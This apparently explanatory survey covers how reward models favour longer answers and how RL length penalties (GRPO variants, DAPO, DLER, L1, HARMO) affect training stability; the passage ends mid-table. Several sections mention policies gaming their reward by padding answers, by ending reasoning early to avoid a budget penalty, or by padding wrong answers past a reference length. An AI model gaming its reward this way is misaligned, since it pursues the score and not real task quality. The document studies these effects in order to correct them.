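The judges that evaluate a trained policy can share the reward model's bias, so a higher score may simply reflect longer answers. ODIN's developers therefore ran many training runs with different settings and plotted each checkpoint's score against its average response length. They then compared the best score that each method reached at a given length, known as its Pareto front. GPT-4 compared each policy with the original model on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing every pair in both orders, and the score was

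$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}}.$$

A policy with 150 wins, 60 losses and 90 ties would score 80, and one with as many wins as losses against the original model would score 50.

ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every length from 210 tokens upwards (the original model averaged 220). This held for PPO and for ReMax, a simpler algorithm whose baseline is the reward of a response built from the most probable token at each step. The comparison favoured the ordinary reward model in one respect. Its runs also included reward clipping and length penalties and covered a larger range of settings, so it had more runs in which to reach a high score at each length.

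Eight college students also compared policies whose responses had similar average lengths, between 230 and 260 tokens. Each comparison used 60 prompts, with at least three ratings per pair of responses. In every comparison, the students preferred the ODIN policy to one trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. Their guidelines listed brevity as a criterion, but matching the average lengths should have limited its effect. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the policies performed about as well as the original model, and they gained about 2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

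### A curve instead of a straight line

ODIN directly removes only the linear correlation between reward and length. Suppose a reward rises with length up to 100 tokens and falls at the same rate from 100 to 200. If lengths are spread evenly over this range, the linear correlation is zero, but the reward still favours answers of about 100 tokens regardless of their content.

FiMi-RM, the method in Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learns the shape of the relation first. Its training has three stages:

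1. Train an ordinary reward model and leave its length bias in place.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward from the response's length alone. It turns the token count into 32 features and outputs a score $\hat r$ that correlates as closely as possible with the actual reward.
3. Continue training the reward model on human preferences, with an added loss of $|\rho(r, \hat r)|$ that penalises correlation with the predicted score. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network, so that the network can pick up any bias that remains.

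If the network finds the best possible curve and the reward still has zero correlation with it, the average reward is the same at every length, which is a stronger condition than having no linear trend. In practice, both models are approximate, and the correlation is estimated from small batches.

In the fitted curve, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases declined slightly. The turning point may be specific to the training data, which came from Anthropic's set of fairly short helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. A constant penalty per token would correct too little on the steep part of such a curve or too much on the flat part.

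With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the ordinary reward model was right in 80.7 per cent of comparisons when people preferred the longer response and 56.9 per cent when they preferred the shorter. The corresponding figures were 78.6 and 59.5 per cent for ODIN, and 73.6 and 65.7 per cent for FiMi-RM. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 70.1 per cent for both the ordinary model and ODIN, and 69.8 per cent for FiMi-RM.

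Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to pick one of eight responses from the same policy (best-of-eight sampling) and to relabel 8,000 pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives the win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model, statistically adjusted for GPT-4's preference for length, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, best of eight | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Gemma2-9B, best of eight | Gemma2-9B, DPO |
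|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 (148) | 58.6 (254) | 62.9 (179) | 57.4 (267) |
| With length penalty | 69.2 (144) | 57.7 (227) | 62.7 (158) | 57.8 (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4 (115) | 58.9 (244) | 63.5 (168) | 58.0 (214) |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6 (125) | 62.2 (174) | 66.7 (123) | 59.5 (189) |

FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in every column, though its lead over ODIN was 1.2 to 3.3 points. Neither use involves reinforcement learning, which Zhao and colleagues avoided because PPO is resource-intensive and sensitive. The experiments therefore didn't test the reward model against a policy that could adapt to it over hundreds of updates, the setting where Singhal and colleagues saw the strongest effect of length.

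### Rewriting answers to isolate length

All these corrections rely on statistics from existing responses, in which longer answers often also say more. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) instead created new responses that vary length and content separately. They sampled 50,000 pairs from a large preference dataset, all with the longer response preferred, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses in two ways. Some rewrites keep the meaning and change the length, for example by adding or removing filler. Others keep the length and change the content, for example by removing details or substituting information.

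Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. The researchers write versions of A that are about as short as B but keep A's meaning, and count the pair as length-biased if the model prefers B to more than half of them. By this test, 47.4 per cent of pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer were biased. The rate across all comparisons could be quite different.

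For each biased pair, they added two kinds of training example. One labels B as better than the shortened A. The other labels the original A as better than an equally long version with worse content. This produced about 412,000 training pairs in total.

This design has an advantage over removing correlation because it defines bias as a change in score when the content stays the same, so a long answer can still earn a high score for what it says. Its weak point is the first kind of label, which comes from a change in a reward model's preference, with no person confirming that B is better. Shortening A may also have removed details that mattered, in which case the reversal was justified and not a sign of bias. A classifier checked that each rewrite kept its meaning, but small losses are hard to detect.

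On comparisons where people had preferred a clearly shorter response, the additional training raised the reward model's accuracy from 24.9 to 49.3 per cent, while ODIN reached 46.3. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the model may have stopped using length without learning what makes the shorter answer better. Its average on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 48.6 to 50.6 per cent.

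The policy trained on this reward model nevertheless did much better, with a length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat of 37.2 per cent, compared with 19.0 for the policy trained on the original reward model. Its answers were also about half as long. Without the length adjustment, the win rates were 32.6 and 28.5 per cent respectively. Kim and colleagues don't explain how a reward model so close to chance on these tests produced such a gain.

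### When length has value

A basic objection to removing every link between length and reward is that a longer answer is sometimes better because it is longer. An explanation with supporting evidence needs more words than a bare assertion. Suppose that, for some question, 100-token answers have an average quality of 5 out of 10 and 300-token answers average 7. If the average reward has to be the same at every length, a response can earn credit only for being better than others of its length. A short answer of quality 5.5 then scores +0.5 and a long one of quality 6.8 scores −0.2, so training favours the worse answer. Zhao and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether human preferences are entirely independent of length.

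Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the value of length depends on the query. Someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old may want more detail, whereas someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. Their reward model, ALBM, has a quality head and a length head much like ODIN's, but keeps both. A third head reads only the prompt $x$ and produces a weight $p(x)$ for length:

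$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + p(x)\, r^L(x,y).$$

They trained it on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B as the base. The last two columns give separate error rates for comparisons in which people had preferred the longer response and those in which they had preferred the shorter one:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with length | Errors when the longer response was preferred (%) | Errors when the shorter was preferred (%) |
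|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

ODIN and balancing the data both lowered accuracy, as the objection predicts, while ALBM slightly raised it. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy to the ordinary one in 37 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary one in 28 per cent, with the rest tied. The ODIN policy won 28 per cent of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31 per cent. The ALBM policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy, so a preference for longer answers can't explain why GPT-4o favoured it.

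Bu and colleagues call the two groups of comparisons in the table length-sensitive and length-neutral, but they divided them by which response was longer, not by what the query asked for. Lower errors in both groups therefore wouldn't show that the prompt head had recognised which queries need a long answer, because ALBM could get a similar result by applying a moderate preference for length to every prompt.

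One way to look for overcorrection is to compare how often each reward model picks the longer response with how often people do. These percentages follow from the accuracies and error rates above, and the WebGPT row assumes the same share of longer preferred responses that Singhal and colleagues found:

| Test data | People | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 66 | 78 | 73 | – |
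| Anthropic conversations (Qwen2.5-7B) | 58 | 65 | 63 | 57 (FiMi-RM) |
| WebGPT | 56 | 73 | 48 | 59 (ALBM) |

ODIN overcorrected for length on WebGPT and undercorrected on the other two datasets, so the method does not always cause the harm that Bu and colleagues found. FiMi-RM came as close as ALBM to the rate at which humans choose the longer response, without adapting to the query. However, a model can match that rate and still choose the longer response in the wrong cases.

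A more direct test used posts from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. Bu and colleagues lengthened the preferred response and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed. The pattern of length sensitivity across forums was closer to that of human ratings for ALBM than for ODIN. This is some evidence that the prompt head adjusts ALBM's sensitivity to length to suit the prompt, though four forums are a small sample.

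The query-dependent approach therefore partly resolves the objection. It allows length to count more on some prompts than on others, but it learns how much from the same preference data that caused the original problem. If raters overvalue long answers to legal questions because they look thorough, ALBM will learn this bias as if it were a real preference. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the labels, such as comparisons between answers that differ in length but not in content.

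A single weight also can't represent a request for a particular length. It can favour longer or shorter answers, but a user who asks for about 150 words wants neither 50 nor 500. Cai and colleagues found that length-biased reward models were no better than chance at identifying which of two responses obeyed an explicit length limit. Training directly on such limits quickly fixed this, but the models' accuracy at judging content quality rose at first and then declined.

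The proposed solution compares the same response under two prompts, one of which adds a length limit. A preferred response should score higher with its original prompt than with an added limit that it breaks, and a rejected response should score higher with an added limit that it meets than with its original prompt. Because the response doesn't change, the reward model can't tell from length alone which score should be higher, so it has to use the prompt.

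## Length penalties and training stability

Correcting a reward model removes one cause of growing responses, but responses can also grow when a program checks only the final answer and length has no effect on the score. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are especially prone to this. Developers control length for several reasons:

- Responses can keep growing during training without getting better.
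- A response that reaches the token limit before it gives an answer usually counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound.
- Long responses cost more computation and keep users waiting.
- A policy may pad its answers if the reward favours length.

Runaway growth in response length and cut-off responses can destabilise training. A penalty meant to reduce the finished model's cost and padding can also destabilise a run that was stable without it.

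### How the loss lengthens wrong answers

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. With $|y_i|$ as the number of tokens in rollout $i$, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

At the start of an update, the gradient of each token's log-probability in a rollout is weighted by $A_i/(G\,|y_i|)$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the response's length weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers.

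Suppose two of four rollouts are correct and two are wrong, so each wrong one has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer has 200 tokens and the other has 2,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −1/(4 × 200), or −0.00125, and each token of the long one gets −0.000125. Suppose also that the two answers are identical until the 200th token, where one stops and the other writes "Wait" and continues. Both choices led to a wrong answer, but training discourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing.

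Among correct answers the effect reverses, and training favours the shorter ones. The growth in length should therefore come mainly from problems that the policy gets wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias independently. It also compares two versions of iterated supervised fine-tuning. The version that also learned from incorrect responses produced longer outputs than the version that learned only from correct ones.

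There are two common corrections. Dr. GRPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response's own length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which they call a token-level loss. If the two correct answers in the example have 400 tokens each and Dr. GRPO's constant is 4,000, the pushes on the wrong answers are:

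| Loss | Push per token, 200-token answer | Push per token, 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.00125 | −0.000125 |
| DAPO | −0.00033 | −0.00033 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.00003 | −0.00003 |

The important change is that stopping and continuing now get the same weight, since the learning rate can make up for differences in overall size between the rows. DAPO's total covers only one group, so tokens in a group of long responses still get less weight than tokens in a group of short ones. Dr. GRPO's constant removes that difference too.

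To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. After the rise slowed, responses kept growing with GRPO, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. The experiment changed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation together, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

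The bias is older than GRPO. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined do. They suspect the division was carried over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning, also used code with the bias, so part of the growth in response length in those attempts may come from the loss. Many researchers had taken the steady growth of R1-Zero's own responses during training as a sign that it was learning to reason at length.

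Yu and colleagues found that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. Training does little to discourage these when each token contributes only weakly to the gradient. Their token-level loss made length grow more steadily but raised accuracy by only 1 point.

### Responses cut off at the limit

Every training run sets a maximum number of tokens per rollout. If the limit is 20,480 and a rollout would have reached the right answer at 21,000, it is cut off and gets the same reward as a wrong answer. The negative advantage then lowers the probability of every step in a sound derivation. Yu and colleagues call this reward noise, and they tried two remedies.

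The simpler one filters cut-off responses out of the loss, so that training neither encourages nor discourages them. The other adds a soft penalty that starts before the limit. With $L_{\max}$ as the limit and $L_{\text{cache}}$ as the width of a buffer below it, the length reward is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[6pt] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

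The limit is 20,480 tokens and the buffer is 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the buffer and loses 0.5. Before the penalty, correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct answer of this length gets 0.5 and a wrong one gets −1.5. Below 16,384 tokens, a response gains nothing by being shorter, so this penalty cannot by itself drive responses towards a few hundred tokens.

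The ablation started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and added one change at a time. Each score on AIME 2024 averages 32 attempts per problem:

| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + filtering of cut-off responses | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + soft penalty near the limit | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + replacing prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

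Filtering added 6 points and the soft penalty another 3, which is sizeable for changes that affect only the longest responses. But each row of the table includes the changes above it, so the gains depend on the order in which the changes were added, and the table doesn't show how the soft penalty would do without the filter. A gain of 3 points on AIME is only about one more problem solved.

Filtering has its own weakness, because a policy that rambles until it hits the limit receives no penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on a general-purpose reasoning model, also uses a linear penalty in a buffer before the limit, but it gives every cut-off rollout the full penalty so that the policy doesn't learn to use up its whole budget. This brings back some of the noise that filtering removes.

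### Rewards for a particular length

Other length terms try to make responses shorter than the token limit requires. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each rollout's length with the others in its group. If $\ell_i$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest in the group, they compute

$$b_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}.$$

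A correct answer receives a length reward of $b_i$, which falls from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives $\min(0, b_i)$, so its length can lower its reward but never raise it. If all rollouts have the same length, the length reward is zero. Training multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They append an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each prompt, with the number $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and use the reward

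$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n-\ell|,$$

with $\alpha = 0.0003$. A correct answer scores higher than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length unless it misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens. This version, L1-Exact, also pays the policy to fill the requested length when it could finish sooner. A second version, L1-Max, treats $n$ as a ceiling:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(n-\ell)+0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

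The simplest rule, hard truncation, gives a reward of 0 to any response over the limit and otherwise scores only correctness.

The table below applies these rules to one group of six rollouts. The token limit is 4,000, DAPO's buffer begins at 3,000, and both versions of L1 use a target of 2,000 and an $\alpha$ of 0.0003. Under every rule, a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect answer scores 0 before any length term is applied. Kimi k1.5's length term has a weight of 1.

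| Rollout | Tokens | Hard truncation | DAPO soft penalty | Kimi k1.5 | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Correct | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct | 3,500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | 3,500 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Cut off | 4,000 | 0 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0 |

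Every rule here ranks all the correct answers above all the wrong ones. The rules differ most when a problem is so hard that the group contains only the last three rollouts. Hard truncation and L1-Max then give all three the same reward, so there is no training signal. The other rules still give the highest reward to the shortest wrong answer, and GRPO's normalisation scales up the small differences in reward to unit standard deviation.

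Models trained with L1's reward controlled their length fairly precisely. On mathematics, the average length was within about 3 per cent of the request, while on general reasoning and knowledge questions the error was 20 to 40 per cent. Aggarwal and Welleck compared their 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same starting model fine-tuned without length control. L1-Exact was about 1 per cent less accurate, mainly because it did worse on AIME, and L1-Max was about as accurate. Both did far better than S1, a method that forces the model to stop at a set length or inserts "Wait" to keep it going, leading by 20 to 25 percentage points at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. These comparisons test the method as a whole, without varying the form or weight of the penalty.

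The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) also describes using L1's rewards to train a larger model, with the exact reward for about 300 steps and then the maximum reward for about 100. The developers drew the budget from five values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens so that the model would learn to control its length sooner.

### What goes wrong with hard truncation

Hard truncation multiplies a score for correctness by a score for staying within the length limit, so a short wrong answer gets no reward. Even so, it has tended to lower accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimisation causes this, not the penalty. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on about 40,000 competition problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 rollouts per problem, then corrected three weaknesses in the optimisation one after another.

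They first blame noisy advantages. At the start of training, the variance of the advantages averaged 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 16,000. But with rewards of 0 and 1, the variance within a group can't exceed about 0.27 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these averages were probably measured after the division. By then the variance is about 1 if the group has both successes and failures, and 0 otherwise. The averages therefore probably reflect the share of prompts with mixed results, which is a poor measure of noise.

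The remedy helped all the same. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and then normalises over the whole batch:

$$A_i = \frac{(r_i-\bar r_{\text{group}})-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}}.$$

With GRPO, accuracy on AIME kept falling as responses got shorter. With batch normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up about 3 points higher at a similar length.

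The next problem was lost exploration. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it collapses, the rollouts become nearly identical, and training has few differences to learn from. Clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, contributes to this collapse. Yu and colleagues explain that with a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that would raise it further, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. In the DLER runs, clipping affected only about 1 per cent of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning. Raising only the upper limit kept these tokens in the updates, and entropy rose again after an initial drop.

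The third problem was that many prompts gave no useful comparison between rollouts. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts scored 0 on nearly half the prompts, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 scored 1 on close to 40 per cent of prompts, and the policy's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although it could use 4,000. Liu and colleagues say that the policy had overfitted to the easy prompts. But a group with identical rewards has an advantage of about zero under either normalisation, so these prompts can't directly train the policy to write shorter answers. They probably affect training indirectly, because they leave fewer informative prompts in the batch and their near-zero advantages lower the batch's standard deviation, which enlarges the updates from the remaining prompts.

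DAPO's dynamic sampling solves this by discarding prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward and drawing others until the batch is full. With it, responses shortened quickly and then grew back towards the limit as the policy took on harder problems. The full method, DLER, combines all three corrections. A difficulty-aware version, DA-DLER, trains for another 150 steps with a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems the policy usually solves.

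| Model | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME length (tokens) | Average length on five benchmarks (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 16,916 | 10,499 |
| With DLER | 34.4 | 3,551 | 2,466 |
| With DA-DLER | 34.4 | 2,888 | 2,106 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 13,241 | 7,747 |
| With DLER | 55.6 | 3,230 | 2,405 |
| With DA-DLER | 53.9 | 2,878 | 2,167 |

DLER shortened responses by more than two-thirds without losing accuracy on any of the five benchmarks. Much of the reduction came from wrong answers, which for the 7B model on AIME fell from an average of 736 reasoning steps to 131. Correct answers fell from 245 steps to 108. The average time to answer an AIME problem dropped from 93 to 24 seconds.

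The researchers also tried several other length rewards, including L1-Max, in the same training recipe. None produced answers that were both more accurate and shorter than the rest. Changing the reward only moved the model along the same trade-off between accuracy and length. Truncation also took the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the limit. Laser, an earlier difficulty-aware penalty, did better in this recipe than in the models its developers had released. This is good evidence that the optimiser matters more than the shape of the penalty, at least for these models and for mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

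Training a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, in a similar way cut its average response length by 54 per cent, but its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4 to 63.5. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data being too easy for this model. They recovered the lost accuracy by model merging, in which they took the largest 25 per cent of the changes that training had made to the weights, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original weights. Accuracy rose to 66.7, and responses were still 46 per cent shorter than the original model's.

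### Collapse to short answers

A length penalty can also shorten responses so much that the policy stops reasoning. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses a working definition of collapse in which the average number of reasoning tokens falls below a threshold, such as 500 on a set of competition problems, and accuracy stays at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 steps or more.

The experiments used GRPO with a fixed bonus for short correct answers and a penalty on the length of wrong ones. The penalty's weight was 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Every run with a nonzero weight collapsed. Runs with larger weights tended to collapse sooner, but not in strict order of weight.

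Such a small weight was probably enough because GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight in groups where only length varies. On a problem that the policy can't solve, the shortest failed attempt can therefore be reinforced as strongly as a correct answer on another problem. As attempts get shorter, they solve fewer problems, which creates more such groups.

Rewarding brevity only in correct answers avoids this, but one run without any penalty on wrong answers also collapsed midway through training. The pressure to shorten answers in that run may have come from easy problems. When every rollout is correct, only the brevity bonus varies, and normalisation enlarges it in the same way. The policy then keeps shortening its answers until some of them become wrong. Dynamic sampling based on correctness would remove groups that are all correct or all wrong, but this would also remove the easy problems,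 where shorter answers reduce accuracy the least.

The same incentive appears in systems where a second model controls the reasoning. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that can end a reasoning process to stay within a token budget. If the reward only penalises exceeding the budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by ending the reasoning before the question is solved. The proposed reward therefore also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. Correct answers lose points only for exceeding the budget, and no answer is penalised for deviating from it by up to 10 per cent. HARMO, described in the next section, also penalises short wrong answers.

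Average length alone is a poor warning sign of collapse, because a successful penalty also lowers it. Yu and colleagues track it alongside entropy and accuracy on held-out problems. Very low entropy means the policy has stopped exploring, while very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition.

### Delaying the penalty or limiting it to correct answers

Adding the penalty later can protect early learning. Kimi Team found in preliminary experiments that their length reward could slow training at the start, so they train without it at first, then switch it on at a constant strength. HyperCLOVA X THINK likewise added length control after its main stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A policy that already solves most problems produces fewer groups of responses that differ only in length. The delay doesn't help with problems the policy still can't solve when the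 penalty begins.

Limiting the penalty to correct answers addresses those problems but doesn't define what counts as too long. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) criticises comparing lengths within a group of answers. If four correct answers have 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, Kimi k1.5's rule gives the 8,000-token answer its full bonus, even if the policy once solved the same problem in 2,000. If the target is fixed instead, the penalty needs retuning as responses get shorter during training.

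The paper instead records the shortest correct answer the policy has given to each question and penalises correct answers relative to its length. This standard is stable and adapts to each question, but a single lucky guess with almost no reasoning would set a record that well-reasoned answers can't match.

### Adapting the penalty to difficulty

A fixed length limit allows the same amount of reasoning for a simple sum as for an olympiad problem. Most recent proposals adjust the penalty according to the solve rate, the share of rollouts that solve the problem. In *PACE* (2026), the penalty weakens as the solve rate falls, which leaves room for long reasoning on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* multiplies the penalty on correct answers by $s^{\gamma}$, where $s$ is the solve rate and $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer to a problem that the policy solves a quarter of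 the time gets a quarter of the full penalty. Wrong answers get a fixed fraction of the penalty, regardless of difficulty.

The solve rate is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A problem with a wrong answer key also has a low solve rate, so the policy is allowed a longer answer even though more reasoning won't help. *CODA* (2026) also criticizes ASRR, an earlier method that strengthens its penalty as the solve rate rises. ASRR shortens answers to easy problems but doesn't direct the saved computation to hard ones, so it may still trade accuracy for brevity.

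Length penalties can also adapt too much, a problem that *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) calls over-adaptation. The paper examines a method by Arora and Zanette that compares each response's length with others in its group. After 800 training steps with this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model left out essential steps on easy problems, while its responses to hard problems stayed too long.

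GRPO's normalisation can also weaken an adjustment for difficulty. With 16 rollouts, the standard deviation of the correctness reward is about 0.24 whether one rollout succeeds or 15 do. Normalisation removes any extra weight for hard prompts relative to easy ones, but the penalty still affects how a short correct answer compares with a long one in the same group. *ExpThink* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that a difficulty signal in the reward cancels before it reaches the update.

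*ExpThink* replaces the standard deviation with the number of correct rollouts, $|\mathcal{C}|$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{|\mathcal{C}|+\epsilon}.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, a single success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of about +0.94. With 15 successes, each success gets +0.004 and the failure gets −0.06. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems until the policy can solve them. If wrong answers received a length penalty, the formula could destabilize training, because in a group with no successes it would divide small differences in length by the tiny constant $\epsilon$. *ExpThink* builds on DAPO's training loop, whose dynamic sampling discards such groups.

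DA-DLER directly tests whether adapting to difficulty helps once the optimiser works well. As the earlier table shows, it shortened the average response by a further 15 per cent for the 1.5B model and 10 per cent for the 7B model. The smaller model's accuracy on AIME didn't change, but the larger model's fell by 1.7 points. In this case, adaptation mainly saved more tokens on easy problems.

### Current practice

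The corrections to the loss have spread furthest. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a study of reasoning depth, uses DAPO as its default algorithm, with the token-level loss, dynamic sampling and the higher upper clipping limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. A few papers and model reports aren't enough to show what most developers do, particularly at companies that don't publish their methods, but dividing each response's loss by its own length is no longer a safe default.

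Papers agree less on how to treat long responses. DAPO filters out those that hit the limit, Apriel-Reasoner gives them the full penalty, and DLER gives them a reward of zero. To save computation, Apriel-Reasoner uses a length penalty that it relaxes on hard problems, while HyperCLOVA X THINK follows a token budget in the prompt. A developer who wants only stable training may not need these compute-saving terms, since DAPO's soft penalty does not penalize responses below the buffer.

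## Two complete reward recipes worked through

Most length penalties encourage a policy to write less, but two reward recipes published in October 2025 show that a length term can encourage either longer or shorter answers. HARMO, which Gulhane and Indurthi developed for models that answer questions about images, penalises some answers for being too short. The recipe in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) penalises answers for being too long, especially when the reasoning before them is short.

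### How HARMO scores an answer

HARMO starts with an accuracy score. When a question has a known answer, a rule checks the response against it. For open-ended questions, a 7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scores the response. HARMO then adds a length term and a format term, which rewards responses that put the reasoning and the final answer between the required tags.

The length term penalises a wrong answer only if it is shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group. Suppose the policy writes two correct answers, of 120 and 200 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 60 and 150 tokens. The shortest correct answer has 120 tokens, so the term penalises only the 60-token answer.

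To see the effect on training, suppose that correctness is worth 1 point and that the penalty on the 60-token answer is 0.5. HARMO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Tokens | Below 120? | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 | No | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| Correct | 200 | No | +0.50 | +0.63 |
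| Wrong | 60 | Yes | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Wrong | 150 | No | −0.50 | −0.38 |

Training now discourages the short wrong answer more than twice as strongly as the long one. This makes sense if the policy often fails because it guesses before working through the problem. The two correct answers still have the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the 120-token answer over the 200-token one.

The reference length depends heavily on a single answer. If the policy guesses correctly in five tokens, hardly any wrong answer in that group can count as too short. If its only correct answer has 3,000 tokens, almost every wrong answer is penalized, including some with plenty of reasoning. A policy can also avoid the penalty by padding a wrong answer until it passes the reference length.

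When no answer in the group is correct, there is no reference length, so no length penalty applies. This avoids rewarding the shortest of several failed attempts, as many other length penalties do. But unless the developer supplies a substitute length, the term also can't encourage longer reasoning on problems the policy never solves, where stopping too early may be most common.

### What each part of HARMO contributed

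Gulhane and Indurthi trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small vision-language model, with eight rollouts per prompt, a KL weight of 0.001 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. They added the parts of the reward one at a time and averaged the results over three training runs. MathVerse, MATH-Vision and MathVista test mathematics with images, while MMMU and MMMU-Pro cover many university subjects. The last column is the simple average of the five scores.

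| Reward | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | MathVista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.77 | 21.68 | 61.30 | 47.78 | 31.10 | 39.33 |
| Accuracy | 40.38 | 25.49 | 67.20 | 48.56 | 30.98 | 42.52 |
| Accuracy and format | 41.88 | 25.92 | 67.40 | 48.00 | 32.08 | 43.06 |
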